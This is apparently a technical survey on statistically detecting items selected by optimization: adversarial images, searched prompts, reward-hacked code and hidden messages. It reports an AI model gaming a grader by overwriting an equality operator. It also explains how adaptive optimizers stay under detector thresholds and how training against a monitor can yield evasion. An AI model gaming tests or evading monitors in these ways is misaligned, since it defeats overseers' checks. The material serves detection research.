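# Detecting that an input or output was selected by optimization against a model

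## What it means to be selected by optimization

Detecting selection by optimization means working out whether a search picked an item because of how some model or rule scores it. The item may be a model's input, such as a photograph or a prompt, or its output, such as an answer or a computer program. Largely separate groups of researchers study these cases, under names such as adversarial examples, reward hacking and steganography (hiding a message so that no one notices it exists). The statistical problem is much the same in all of them, so someone building a detector in one area can learn from the failures in another.

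### Five cases

The oldest case is the altered image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced a one-step method for changing the answer of an image classifier, a program that assigns pictures to categories. The method changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error. An input changed in this way is called an adversarial example. In the standard illustration, reprinted in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a photograph of a panda still looks like a panda after the change, but the classifier labels it a gibbon. Newer models have the same weakness. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) made subtle changes to images that led GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to describe a different scene, with success rates of up to 97%.

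A search can also produce prompts. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) used an algorithm to find strings that make a language model continue just as it would after an ordinary sentence. For the sentence "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass", the algorithm returned a string that starts "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas goat". The string contains nothing harmful, but a children's story would be very unlikely to start that way.

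For answers, the score is usually a reward used in training, often the output of a reward model, a second model trained to predict human preference. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an unintended verbal tic to such a reward. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. When the company audited its training data, it found that in 76.2% of the datasets, a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to answers to the same problem that didn't.

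Code that games its tests is an example of reward hacking, or earning a high score through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a run in which OpenAI's o3 overwrote a software library's equality operator. The grader's comparison of o3's result with the correct one then always returned true. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) lists similar tricks, including a program that exits before any test can run.

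Selection can hide a message in an ordinary e-mail. Suppose two people share a secret rule that maps any e-mail to a number from 0 to 15, with each number equally likely. To send the number 11, one of them has a language model draft e-mails about lunch until a draft maps to 11, then sends that one. This takes 16 drafts on average, and the chosen e-mail carries four hidden bits while still being about lunch.

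### The common form

Each case has a reference distribution (the items one would see without a search), a score that the search increases, and an optimizer that does the searching.

| Item | Reference distribution | Score | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image | Photographs as cameras take them | The classifier's error | Gradient descent on the pixels |
| Searched prompt | Prompts that people write | Match between the model's continuations and a target | Repeated word swaps guided by gradients |
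| Tuned answer | Answers from the model before the reward | The reward | Reinforcement learning |
| Code that games its tests | Honest attempts at the task | The test suite's pass mark | Reinforcement learning, earlier on |
| Text with a hidden message | Notes the sender might have sent anyway | 1 if the text encodes the message, otherwise 0 | Drafting until one fits |

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that training optimizes against an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, whether the score comes from human preferences, AI judges or automatic checks such as unit tests.

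Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, write the aim behind most methods of tuning a language model in one line. Let π_ref(x) be the probability of item x under the reference distribution and r(x) its score. The optimizer looks for the distribution π that maximizes

E_π[r(x)] − (1/λ) · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score. The second is a charge for moving away from the reference distribution, measured by KL divergence (defined below), and a larger λ makes moving cheaper. The solution has an exact form:

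π_λ(x) = π_ref(x) · e^{λ r(x)} / Z(λ),

where Z(λ) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimizer tilts the reference distribution towards high scores. With λ = 1, an item that scores three points above another becomes about twenty times likelier relative to it than before. Two items with the same score keep their old proportions, so in this ideal case all the evidence of selection lies in the score itself.

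Real optimizers only approximate the tilt, and the way they do so leaves marks on the result. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) shows this for prompts. A search that optimizes only how strongly a prompt brings out a given answer tends to end in gibberish, because its objective ignores the reference distribution. *BayesPrompt* adds a term for how natural the prompt is. Even with this term, step-by-step greedy search from a random start gave stilted strings, while a sampler that drew prompts in proportion to both terms came close to human questions. Garbled text is therefore a sign only of certain search methods.

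The objective for images has a similar form. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) minimize ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where x is the original picture, x′ is the altered one, and ℓ is a loss that is low when the classifier gives the wrong label the attacker chose. The constant c sets the balance between staying close to x and fooling the classifier. Because the distance is measured from a single photograph rather than from a distribution, closeness to x does not show whether x′ is typical of photographs.

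When the optimizer worked on the model rather than the item, whether an output counts as optimized depends on the reference distribution. METR points out that o3 receives no reward for its scores in METR's evaluations, so its behaviour there is evidence of a habit learned in training. ChatGPT's goblin habit also spread beyond the responses that were rewarded. OpenAI applied the reward only under the nerdy personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, yet during training the use of creature words rose by nearly the same proportion without that personality. Nearly everything a modern chatbot writes is optimized relative to the model before reinforcement learning, but only the answers that someone went on to select are optimized relative to the released chatbot. A claim to detect optimization therefore means little unless the reference distribution is specified.

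### Questions that look the same

Whether a text was selected by optimization is a separate question from whether it is harmful, though the two are easy to confuse. A plain request for help in poisoning a neighbour is harmful, but nobody optimized it. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) used an automatic optimizer to search for instructions that would help a language model with school mathematics. The top-scoring prompt for one model was in the style of *Star Trek*, and it was readable and harmless.

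Search can even improve an output. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimized answers against a smaller model, the large model's rating first rose and later fell. The fall is over-optimization, where pushing a proxy score further lowers the true quality it stands for. Search also produced the answers from the period when the rating was rising, and those were better than the answers it started with.

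A high score alone does not prove that an item was selected by optimization, since a careful, honest answer may get a high score from a reward model on the first draft. The strength of the evidence depends on how often ordinary items score that high.

Oddness is also distinct from selection by optimization. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurements. The researchers gave a leading reward model strings of random tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which scored −3.42 on average. Reference answers written by GPT-5 averaged +17.48. Gibberish found by reinforcement learning averaged +33.64 with one version of their method and +43.78 with another. A detector of strange text would flag both the random strings and the optimized ones, though only the optimized ones came from a search, and it would pass the note about lunch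 because that text looks ordinary.

Whether a machine wrote a text does not determine whether it was selected by optimization either. A person who rewords a request forty times until a model complies has run a search by hand, while a chatbot's first reply to a question about train times is machine-written but was not chosen from several candidates. Intent doesn't matter either. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) counts a model that training has made too agreeable as an adversarial case, with the training signal as the adversary.

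### Three kinds of search

Gradient descent needs access to a model's inner workings. A neural network is a differentiable function, so one can compute how the score would change with a tiny change to each input number, and then step in the favourable direction. The panda recipe is a single such step,

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ),

where J is the classifier's error, ∇ₓJ its gradient with respect to the pixels, and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel. With ε = 0.25, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports an error rate of 99.9% for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. Stronger attacks take many small steps. Text comes in whole tokens and does not allow small steps, so the usual algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, uses the gradient to draw up a shortlist of replacements for each position, tries a batch of random swaps from the shortlists, keeps the best and starts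 again. An attacker who cannot see inside the target can compute gradients on other models and hope that the result carries over. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did so, and reached success rates of up to 93% without sending the target model a single query while they built the attack.

Best-of-N, the simplest search, draws N samples, scores them all, and keeps the highest. With N = 1, there is no search. Everything it returns is something the model could have produced anyway. Khalaf and colleagues compare its weakness to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. The top-scoring sample of a thousand likewise tends to be one whose score is too high. Many practical methods repeat this step with edits in between. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites a system that kept revising its own instructions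 and retaining the versions that an AI judge rated highly. One revision raised the judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system got no more precise at finding defects, which was its actual job.

Reinforcement learning changes the model that produces the outputs. In the variant that Zhang and colleagues used, a model writes eight responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in above-average responses and lowers it for the rest. After enough rounds, the model gives high-scoring output at the first attempt, so there are no rejected drafts to find. Since each round starts from the result of the last, the model can come to produce outputs that its first version would practically never have written.

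The same score can be optimized in more than one way. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) used simple rewording, gradient search and reinforcement learning in turn to test reward models that grade step-by-step reasoning, and each method exposed different weaknesses. Under reinforcement learning, the scores became nearly perfect while the share of correct answers stayed the same.

### Measuring the trace and the detector

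A fingerprint is a measurable property that is more common in optimized items than in the reference distribution. Several candidates recur.

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is e raised to the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model assigned to each token given the preceding ones. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the average uncertainty of picking among 20 equally likely tokens. Activations are the intermediate values a network computes as it runs, and a probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from them. Melamed and colleagues trained probes on the activations at the last token to separate garbled prompts from their natural counterparts. Chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, and a person or a second model can read it for signs of a plan to cheat.

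KL divergence describes a whole distribution rather than a single item. It is the average of log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) over optimized items, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For the note about lunch, the rule keeps one draft in sixteen and makes each kept draft sixteen times likelier than before, so the KL divergence is log 16, or about 2.8 nats. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across different kinds of search, because reinforcement learning produced a much larger divergence than best-of-N for a similar gain, and because a model can drift in ways unrelated to the score.

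A detector uses a fingerprint to flag optimized items, normally by comparing a reading with an alarm level. The true positive rate is the share of optimized items it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary items it flags. Judging a detector requires both rates. Carlini and Wagner found that two early image detectors could catch 70% of adversarial examples on a set of small colour photographs, but only at a false positive rate of 40%.

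Published work often summarizes a detector's performance with AUROC or F1. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen optimized item gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC averages over all alarm levels, including ones too loose for anyone to use. F1 combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of alarms that are correct, as twice their product divided by their sum. It depends heavily on the mix of items. A detector with a 70% true positive rate and a 40% false positive rate has an F1 of 0.67 on 100 optimized and 100 ordinary items, but 0.03 on 100 optimized and 10,000 ordinary items. An F1 from a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to performance where optimized items are rare.

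### What the optimizer knows

How well a detector works also depends on whether the search took it into account. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of adversary knowledge. A zero-knowledge adversary does not know there is a detector and searches against the model alone. This is the easiest test, and a detector that fails it will fail the harder ones.

A perfect-knowledge adversary has the whole detector, including its parameters, and writes a new objective that rewards fooling the model and the detector together. A limited-knowledge adversary knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but does not have the trained detector or the exact training data. It therefore trains a substitute on similar data, searches against the substitute, and tests whether the result also gets past the original. In both cases the optimizer is adaptive, because its objective includes staying below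 the detector's alarm threshold.

The scheme comes from attacks on image classifiers, and it fits the training of models less well. Suppose a developer runs a monitor during reinforcement learning and subtracts reward whenever the monitor catches the model cheating. The training algorithm has no copy or description of the monitor, but it receives a very large number of the monitor's verdicts, which may be enough to produce a model that evades it. METR warns against this remedy on the grounds that it also rewards cheating too subtle for the monitor to catch.

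Anyone building a detector needs to know what trace search leaves and whether that trace remains when the search is penalized for it. The second question is harder to test, because if alarms fall after the penalty is added, the cheating could have stopped or could have shifted to a form the detector misses. Distinguishing these cases requires a held-out detector that never contributed to the penalty.

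## Setting up the test and working out its power

The test is simplest to analyse when the tester knows which score the optimizer used and the optimizer did nothing to hide the selection. Suppose a company pays a supplier for a chatbot's first answer to each question, but suspects that the supplier has the chatbot write many answers and submits the one that a public reward model rates highest. The company can run the same reward model on the answers it receives. It then has to decide how high a score is suspicious, and work out how often the answers it flags will have been selected this way.

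### Testing against a known score

A raw score means little by itself, so the test uses the item's quantile U, the share of reference items that score no higher. To estimate U, the company has the chatbot answer the same question many times, scores the answers, and ranks the submitted answer among them. The question has to be the same because a reward model may score every answer to one question higher than every answer to another. The number of fresh answers limits how strict the test can be. With 99 fresh answers, an answer that was not selected by optimization still ranks first one time in a hundred, so even a test that flags only top-ranked answers has a false positive rate of 1%.

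If nobody searched, U is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Under best-of-N, the winner's quantile lies below u only if the quantiles of all N drafts do, which has probability u^N. The density of U is therefore N·u^(N−1), which piles up near 1 as N grows. An alarm that sounds when U exceeds 1 − a has a false positive rate of a. Its true positive rate, which statisticians call its power, is

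power = 1 − (1 − a)^N.

When the false positive rate a is small, the test's power is close to 1 − e^(−aN), where N is the number of drafts, so power depends almost entirely on aN.

| Drafts (N) | Power at a 1% false positive rate | AUROC | Largest edge | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15% | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 0.999 | 0.99 | 5.91 |

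The AUROC is the chance that the best of N drafts outscores one fresh draft, which is N/(N + 1). For N = 16 the AUROC is 0.94, which is high, but at a 1% false positive rate the detector misses 85% of the selected answers.

The edge is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, and the table gives its largest value over all alarm levels. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the formula for this maximum, (1/N)^(1/(N−1)) − (1/N)^(N/(N−1)). For N = 16, the edge is largest when the test flags every answer scoring above the 83rd percentile of unselected answers, which catches 95% of the selected answers and falsely flags 17% of the unselected ones.

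### When the KL formula is exact

The last column of the table follows from the density of U:

KL = ∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · ln(N·u^(N−1)) du = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound for language models, though many papers had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Drawing more samples can at most make the better output certain, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

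The formula fails in this example because the same output is drawn repeatedly. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single output has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. It is therefore nearly exact for long answers, where drawing the same text twice is very unlikely, but may be badly off for one-word answers. Mroueh shows that the formula is exact when every output has its own score and the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function.

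Ties also reduce the test's power. Suppose the score records only whether a program passes its tests, and a share p of honest programs pass. Even if every searched program passes, a pass is only 1/p times as likely with a search as without one. To hold the false positive rate at a, the detector can flag only a share a/p of the passing programs, chosen at random, so its power is at most a/p. If half of honest programs pass, a detector that uses only this score and has a 1% false positive rate catches at most 2% of searched programs.

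### Why a threshold is the best test

In the ideal case, the company cannot improve the test by also looking at the answer's length or wording. The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) shows that, for any given false positive rate, the most powerful test between two fully specified distributions flags the items with the highest likelihood ratio, which is the item's probability under one distribution divided by its probability under the other. For best-of-N without ties, this ratio is N·u^(N−1), which depends only on the quantile u and rises with it, so flagging the highest ratios is the same as flagging the highest scores.

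The likelihood ratio of the previous section's tilted distribution against the reference distribution also rises with the score r(x) and depends on nothing else about x. It equals e^{r(x)/β}/Z, where β = 1/λ. The ranking of items is the same for every β and every N, so the company can run the best test without knowing how hard the supplier searched. Khalaf and colleagues prove that the ratio also rises with the score for Best-of-Poisson, a variant in which the optimizer draws a random number of samples each time.

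Nobody can sample directly from the tilted distribution of a large language model, because computing Z would mean summing over every possible text, but simple methods come close. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses one that draws n samples and picks one of them at random, with probability proportional to e^{r/β}. For scores between 0 and 1, the divergence between the tilted distribution and the distribution of the picked sample is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n. With β = 1 and n = 16, the bound is 0.017 nats, so the threshold test is very nearly the best test against this kind of search too.

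The KL divergence alone does not determine the test's power. If reference scores follow a normal distribution, tilting shifts the bell curve upwards without changing its width. At the three KL values in the table, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would catch 34%, 64% and 87% of tilted items, compared with 15%, 63% and nearly 100% under best-of-N. Best-of-N scores are less spread out than tilted scores, so most fall below the detection threshold when there are few drafts and nearly all exceed it when there are many.

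### What an alarm is worth

Suppose the supplier delivers 100,000 answers, 100 of which it picked from 100 drafts each. At a 1% false positive rate, the test flags about 63 of those 100. It also flags about 999 of the other 99,900, so only about 6% of the flagged answers were picked this way.

A stricter alarm level hardly helps. The likelihood ratio N·u^(N−1) never exceeds N, so even a perfect score multiplies the odds that an answer was selected from 100 drafts by only 100. If those odds start at 1 to 999, the chance that the flagged answer was selected is at most 9%. If the supplier had instead used search on one answer in ten, 88% of the alarms at the 1% level would be right. Anyone who reports a detector's alarms therefore needs an estimate of how common searching is. Where searching is rare, a single high score can justify a closer look but not an accusation.

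### When the score is unknown

Suppose the company has a list of 100 reward models that the supplier might have used. Testing all of them at the 1% level would falsely flag as many as 63% of honest answers. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the false positive rate by the number of tests, so each reward model is tested at the 0.01% level. The chance that the test with the right reward model flags an answer chosen from 100 drafts then falls from 63% to 1%, which is about the chance that at least one of the 100 tests flags an honest answer. Because power depends on the product aN, it returns to 63% only if the supplier chooses from 10,000 drafts. The test also needs 9,999 fresh answers to each question.

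Prior knowledge recovers some of this loss. If the company gives half of its 1% allowance to the reward model it suspects most, and that guess is right, the power is 39%. Candidates that nearly always agree also need less correction than Bonferroni applies. Neither remedy helps when a secret key defines the score, as in hidden messages, because a 40-bit key allows a trillion candidates.

### Many items from one source

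Evidence accumulates quickly if the supplier searches on every answer. The likelihood ratio for a batch is the product of the ratios for its answers, so the best test multiplies the quantiles together and flags the batch when the product is too close to 1. If the threshold is set so that the test misses a fixed share of searched batches, the false positive rate falls roughly as e^(−n·KL), where n is the number of answers and KL is the divergence per answer.

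By an exact calculation for best-of-16, the company has to accept a false positive rate of 13% to catch 90% of searches from a single answer. With five answers the rate falls to 0.02%, and with ten to about 4 in 100 million. The exponential rule is within a factor of four of all three rates. A search that is hard to detect from one answer is therefore easy to detect from a handful, provided that the same source used search to select all of them.

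Pooling is much weaker when the supplier searches only occasionally. If 1 answer in 1,000 is the best of 100 drafts and the rest are unselected, the company needs about 200,000 answers for an 80% chance of detecting the search at a 1% false positive rate. Even then, the company learns only that some of the answers came from a search, not which ones.

Pooling also magnifies the effect of errors in the reference distribution. A chatbot update that raises all scores slightly will look like a light search, and collecting more answers will make the company more confident in that false conclusion.

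### How much an optimizer can gain while staying hidden

The analysis so far assumes that the optimizer raises the score as much as it can. An adaptive optimizer would accept a smaller gain to leave less evidence of optimization, and two inequalities describe this tradeoff.

One of them limits the gain. Suppose the reference score has mean μ and is sub-Gaussian with scale s, which means that its extremes are no more common than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Formally, ln E[e^{t(r−μ)}] ≤ t²s²/2 for every t. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a short proof for normal scores that carries over unchanged. It starts from a general fact about any function f:

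E_π[f] ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + ln E_ref[e^f].

Setting f = t(r − μ) and dividing by t gives

gain ≤ KL/t + t·s²/2,

where the gain is the rise in the average score. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2·KL)/s, where it equals s·√(2·KL). Tilting a normal distribution reaches this limit exactly, so no cleverer search could beat it.

By Pinsker's inequality, any detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate is at most √(KL/2), even if the detector has unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the optimizer. At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, the optimizer gains at most 0.2 s and this difference is at most 0.1, so a detector that flags 1% of ordinary items can catch at most 11% of the optimized ones. For normally distributed scores, the actual figure is 1.7%. Above 2 nats the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the detector.

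An optimizer that gains only a fifth of a standard deviation is almost undetectable in a single item. But about 250 items from the same source give an 80% chance of detection at a 1% false positive rate, so small gains are safe mainly for someone who needs them only a few times or can spread them over many identities.

The gain in these formulas is in whatever score has scale s, which may not be the quality anyone wants. Aouad and colleagues prove that when the optimizer learns about the true reward only from M pairwise comparisons, the gain in true reward is also at most s·√(2·ln(1 + 2pM)), where p is the fraction of possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once the KL divergence passes roughly ln(pM), further optimization makes the output easier to detect but cannot make it better. In tests that used a large reward model in place of human judgment, a curve of this form explained 97%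 to 99% of the variation.

An optimizer that has access to the alarm level can avoid detection with less loss of score than by keeping the KL divergence small. It can discard every draft that would set off the alarm and submit the best of the rest. With 100 drafts, normally distributed scores and an alarm at the 99th percentile, its average gain falls only from 2.5 s to 2.1 s. The submitted scores then cluster just below the alarm level, and a test designed for that pattern could detect it. The threshold test is therefore optimal only against an optimizer that doesn't adapt to it.

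### Why heavy tails break the bound on gain

The proof of the gain bound needs E_ref[e^{t(r−μ)}] to be finite. For a heavy-tailed score, the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, so this average is infinite for every positive t. The bound itself also fails for such scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for any heavy-tailed reference distribution, an optimizer can raise the average score by any amount while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily small.

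The construction picks a very high level t and raises the probability of scoring above t to about c/t, without changing the relative odds among items on the same side of t. The average rises by about c or more, because these scores all exceed t. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t)·ln(1/P(r > t)), because the logarithm applies only to the share c/t of items that score above t. For a normal distribution, the logarithm grows like t²/2, so the divergence grows with t, whereas for a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than t and the divergence shrinks toward zero.

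Suppose the original probability of a score above x is x⁻³ for x ≥ 1, which gives a standard deviation of 0.87. An optimizer that produces scores above 1,000 in 0.4% of cases raises the average by 6, with a KL divergence of 0.057 nats from the original distribution. If it instead produces scores above a million in 1 case in 63,000, the average rises by 24 and the divergence falls to 0.0005 nats. For a sub-Gaussian score with the same scale, a divergence of 0.0005 nats limits the rise to less than 0.03.

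Pinsker's inequality still holds here, and it implies that a detector looking at one random item from this source does barely better than chance, since nearly all the items are ordinary. But a quantile test would immediately flag the rare item that scores above a million. The tester therefore has to check every item from this kind of optimizer, because a sample would probably miss the few with extreme scores.

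When errors in the score have a heavy tail and true quality has a light tail, the average score can grow without bound while true quality ends up no better than before the search. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A KL penalty, the usual safeguard in training, does not rule this out.

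It is uncertain how far this threatens real reward models. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts written by one language model with the reward model Starling 7B and found a roughly normal distribution. They also searched for token strings with high scores. The language model would almost never write the best string they found, so a policy that used it 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the model and gained only 0.026 points. A far stronger search finds far higher scores, as the record-scoring gibberish in the previous section shows, but those strings threaten the KL bound only if the reference model has a reasonable chance of writing them. A score with an upper limit, such as a pass/fail grade, cannot have a heavy tail.

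Plain best-of-N is also much safer than the theorem alone suggests, because it makes no item more than N times as likely as before. In the example above, the optimizer made the top scores about 16 trillion times likelier. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a broad family of heavy-tailed scores, the gain from best-of-N grows no faster than a power of ln N. It recommends replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a related measure that more heavily penalizes making a few items vastly likelier, and shows that this restores a finite limit on the gain.

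### Selection and merit

If the supplier has hired an expert, the expert's answers will set off the company's alarm simply because they are good, even though nobody chose among drafts. The quantile test considers only two possibilities, that an answer came from a search or from the reference distribution, and the expert's answers came from neither.

A simple model shows what could separate the two. Let the score be the true quality X plus an independent error Z, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues derive the expected quality of an item with a given score:

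E[X | score] = E[X] + (score − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If quality and error vary equally, half of an item's lead over the average score is real and half is luck. Suppose both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of 100 drafts then scores about 3.5 on average, with a true quality of about 1.8. An expert whose answers have an average quality of 3.5 gets similar scores without relying on lucky errors.

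To tell the selected answer from the expert's, the company can use a second grader whose errors are independent of the first's. On average, this grader will give the selected answer about 1.8 and the expert's answer about 3.5, but its errors can hide the difference on a single answer. If the company accepts a 1% risk of accusing an honest expert, it will recognize a selected answer only 19% of the time. With ten answers from the same source, it will succeed 99% of the time.

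The second grader cannot help the company tell a selected draft from an honest first draft that happened to score 3.5. Best-of-N selects only by score, so among drafts with equal scores, the selected ones have the same mix of quality and luck as the others. The company can still use the second grade to check whether the answer deserves its score.

How much merit a high score implies depends on the errors. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study questions with right and wrong answers and let the two groups have different score distributions. When right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-N helps at first and then does harm, because the highest scores of all belong to wrong answers. The turning point comes at roughly

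N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, the turning point is about 7 drafts. With a difference of 0.3 in the standard deviations it is about 260.

If scores for right answers have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, scores for wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, and there are equal numbers of each, then an answer that scores 2 is right 69% of the time. That falls to 37% for a score of 4 and less than 2% for a score of 6. Heavy-tailed errors have a similar effect. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of items scoring above a threshold falls back to the average for all items as the threshold rises.

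The second measurement is useful only if its errors are independent of those in the first. A reward model trained on the same human ratings may overrate the same answers, so its agreement would be weak evidence of their quality. Tests that the optimizer never ran against, or people who check the facts, are better choices. Gao and colleagues point out that with independent, normally distributed errors, true quality would always rise with the score. In their experiments, true quality eventually fell, so the errors of real reward models do not follow this simple model, and the share of a high score that is due to luck has to be measured.

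## Testing images for adversarial changes

The tests in the previous section require the item's score. For a photograph, that score is the classifier's error, which the tester cannot compute without the correct label, and the label is what the classifier is supposed to provide. The tester also cannot sample new photographs of the same scene to rank the picture against. Image detectors therefore look for side effects of the attacker's search. These are often strong when the attacker ignores the detector, but most fade when the attacker takes it into account.

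### Why a search might leave a trace

Carlini and Wagner minimize the size of the change plus a misclassification loss. This loss falls as the score of the attacker's chosen label rises relative to the highest score among the other labels, and stops falling once the chosen label leads by a margin the attacker has set. Other attacks limit the size of the change and try to maximize the classifier's error within that limit. The most common, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small gradient steps and brings the total change back within the limit after each one. Researchers measure the size of the change either as the largest change to any pixel value (the L∞ distance) or as the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the L2 distance).

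If the margin is zero, the search stops just past the border between two labels, and a little random noise may push the picture back. The search also picks changes for their effect on the classifier, whether or not photographs vary in that way, so the resulting picture may have features that are rare in photographs. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (Fisher, Shahar and Resheff, 2024) suggests that an attack mainly changes the activations that drive the classifier's answer, and that many other neurons may still carry information about the true class.

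The attacker's objective does not require any of these effects. They appear because the objective does not penalize them, and an attacker can add a penalty for them.

### What the detectors compute

The most direct approach is to train a network to tell altered images from ordinary ones. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) gave the classifier an extra label for altered images. Other groups trained a separate yes-or-no detector or attached one to the classifier's inner layers. Such a network mostly learns the traces of the attacks in its training set. When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the inner-layer detector, it caught 99% of images from two simple attacks. Against their own stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and falsely flagged 28% of ordinary images.

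A second approach uses fixed statistics of the pixels. Principal component analysis rewrites each picture as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much the training pictures vary along them. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel found that altered handwritten digits had unusually large weights on the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the blank border that the dataset's creators added around each digit. The border pixels are nearly always zero in an ordinary image, but an attack that changes every pixel makes them slightly positive. The difference disappeared on colour photographs, which have no blank border.

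Statistics of activations carry more information. Fisher and colleagues draw 100,000 random sets of 50 neurons for each class and average the activations in each set. They keep the 20 sets whose averages best separate real members of the class from pictures altered to look like members. For a new picture, the detector multiplies the probabilities of the 20 averages under each hypothesis, real or altered, and takes the ratio of the two products, as in the Neyman–Pearson test. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it caught 96.5% to 98.7% of altered pictures at a 1% false positive rate. The detector had trained on pictures from the same attacks, which stopped as soon as the classifier was 70% confident in the wrong label, usually within ten steps.

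Density methods ask whether a picture's activations lie among those of ordinary pictures with the same label. Kernel density estimation averages a similarity over the training pictures X_t that share the predicted label t:

KDE(x) = (1/|X_t|) · Σ_{s ∈ X_t} exp(−‖a(x) − a(s)‖²/σ²),

where a(x) is the activation vector in the last hidden layer and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. A low value suggests that the search has pushed the picture into an empty region. The Mahalanobis distance is a cheaper alternative. It measures how far a(x) lies from the class average, counting a step more heavily in directions where ordinary pictures vary little.

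Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. For points on a flat sheet, doubling the radius quadruples the number of neighbours, which corresponds to two dimensions. An image outside the region of ordinary photographs should have neighbours spread over more directions, and so a higher dimension. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) names two existing detectors for adversarial images, local intrinsic dimensionality and the Mahalanobis distance.

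The remaining detectors disturb the picture or the network and watch the response. One of them uses dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on each run. With F_r(x) as the output on run r, the detector computes

U(x) = average of ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖average of F_r(x)‖²,

which is zero if every run gives the same output. A picture just past a border should give unstable outputs and a high U.

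A longer search can reverse this fingerprint. Dathathri, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples using Neural Fingerprinting*, tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, using an attack that was not designed to avoid detection. When the attack stopped at the first wrong label, the dropout test had an AUROC of 0.82. When it ran for 50 steps, the AUROC fell to 0.03, meaning that an ordinary photograph nearly always looked more suspicious than an altered one. The longer search had probably moved the images deep into the wrong class, where outputs are stable.

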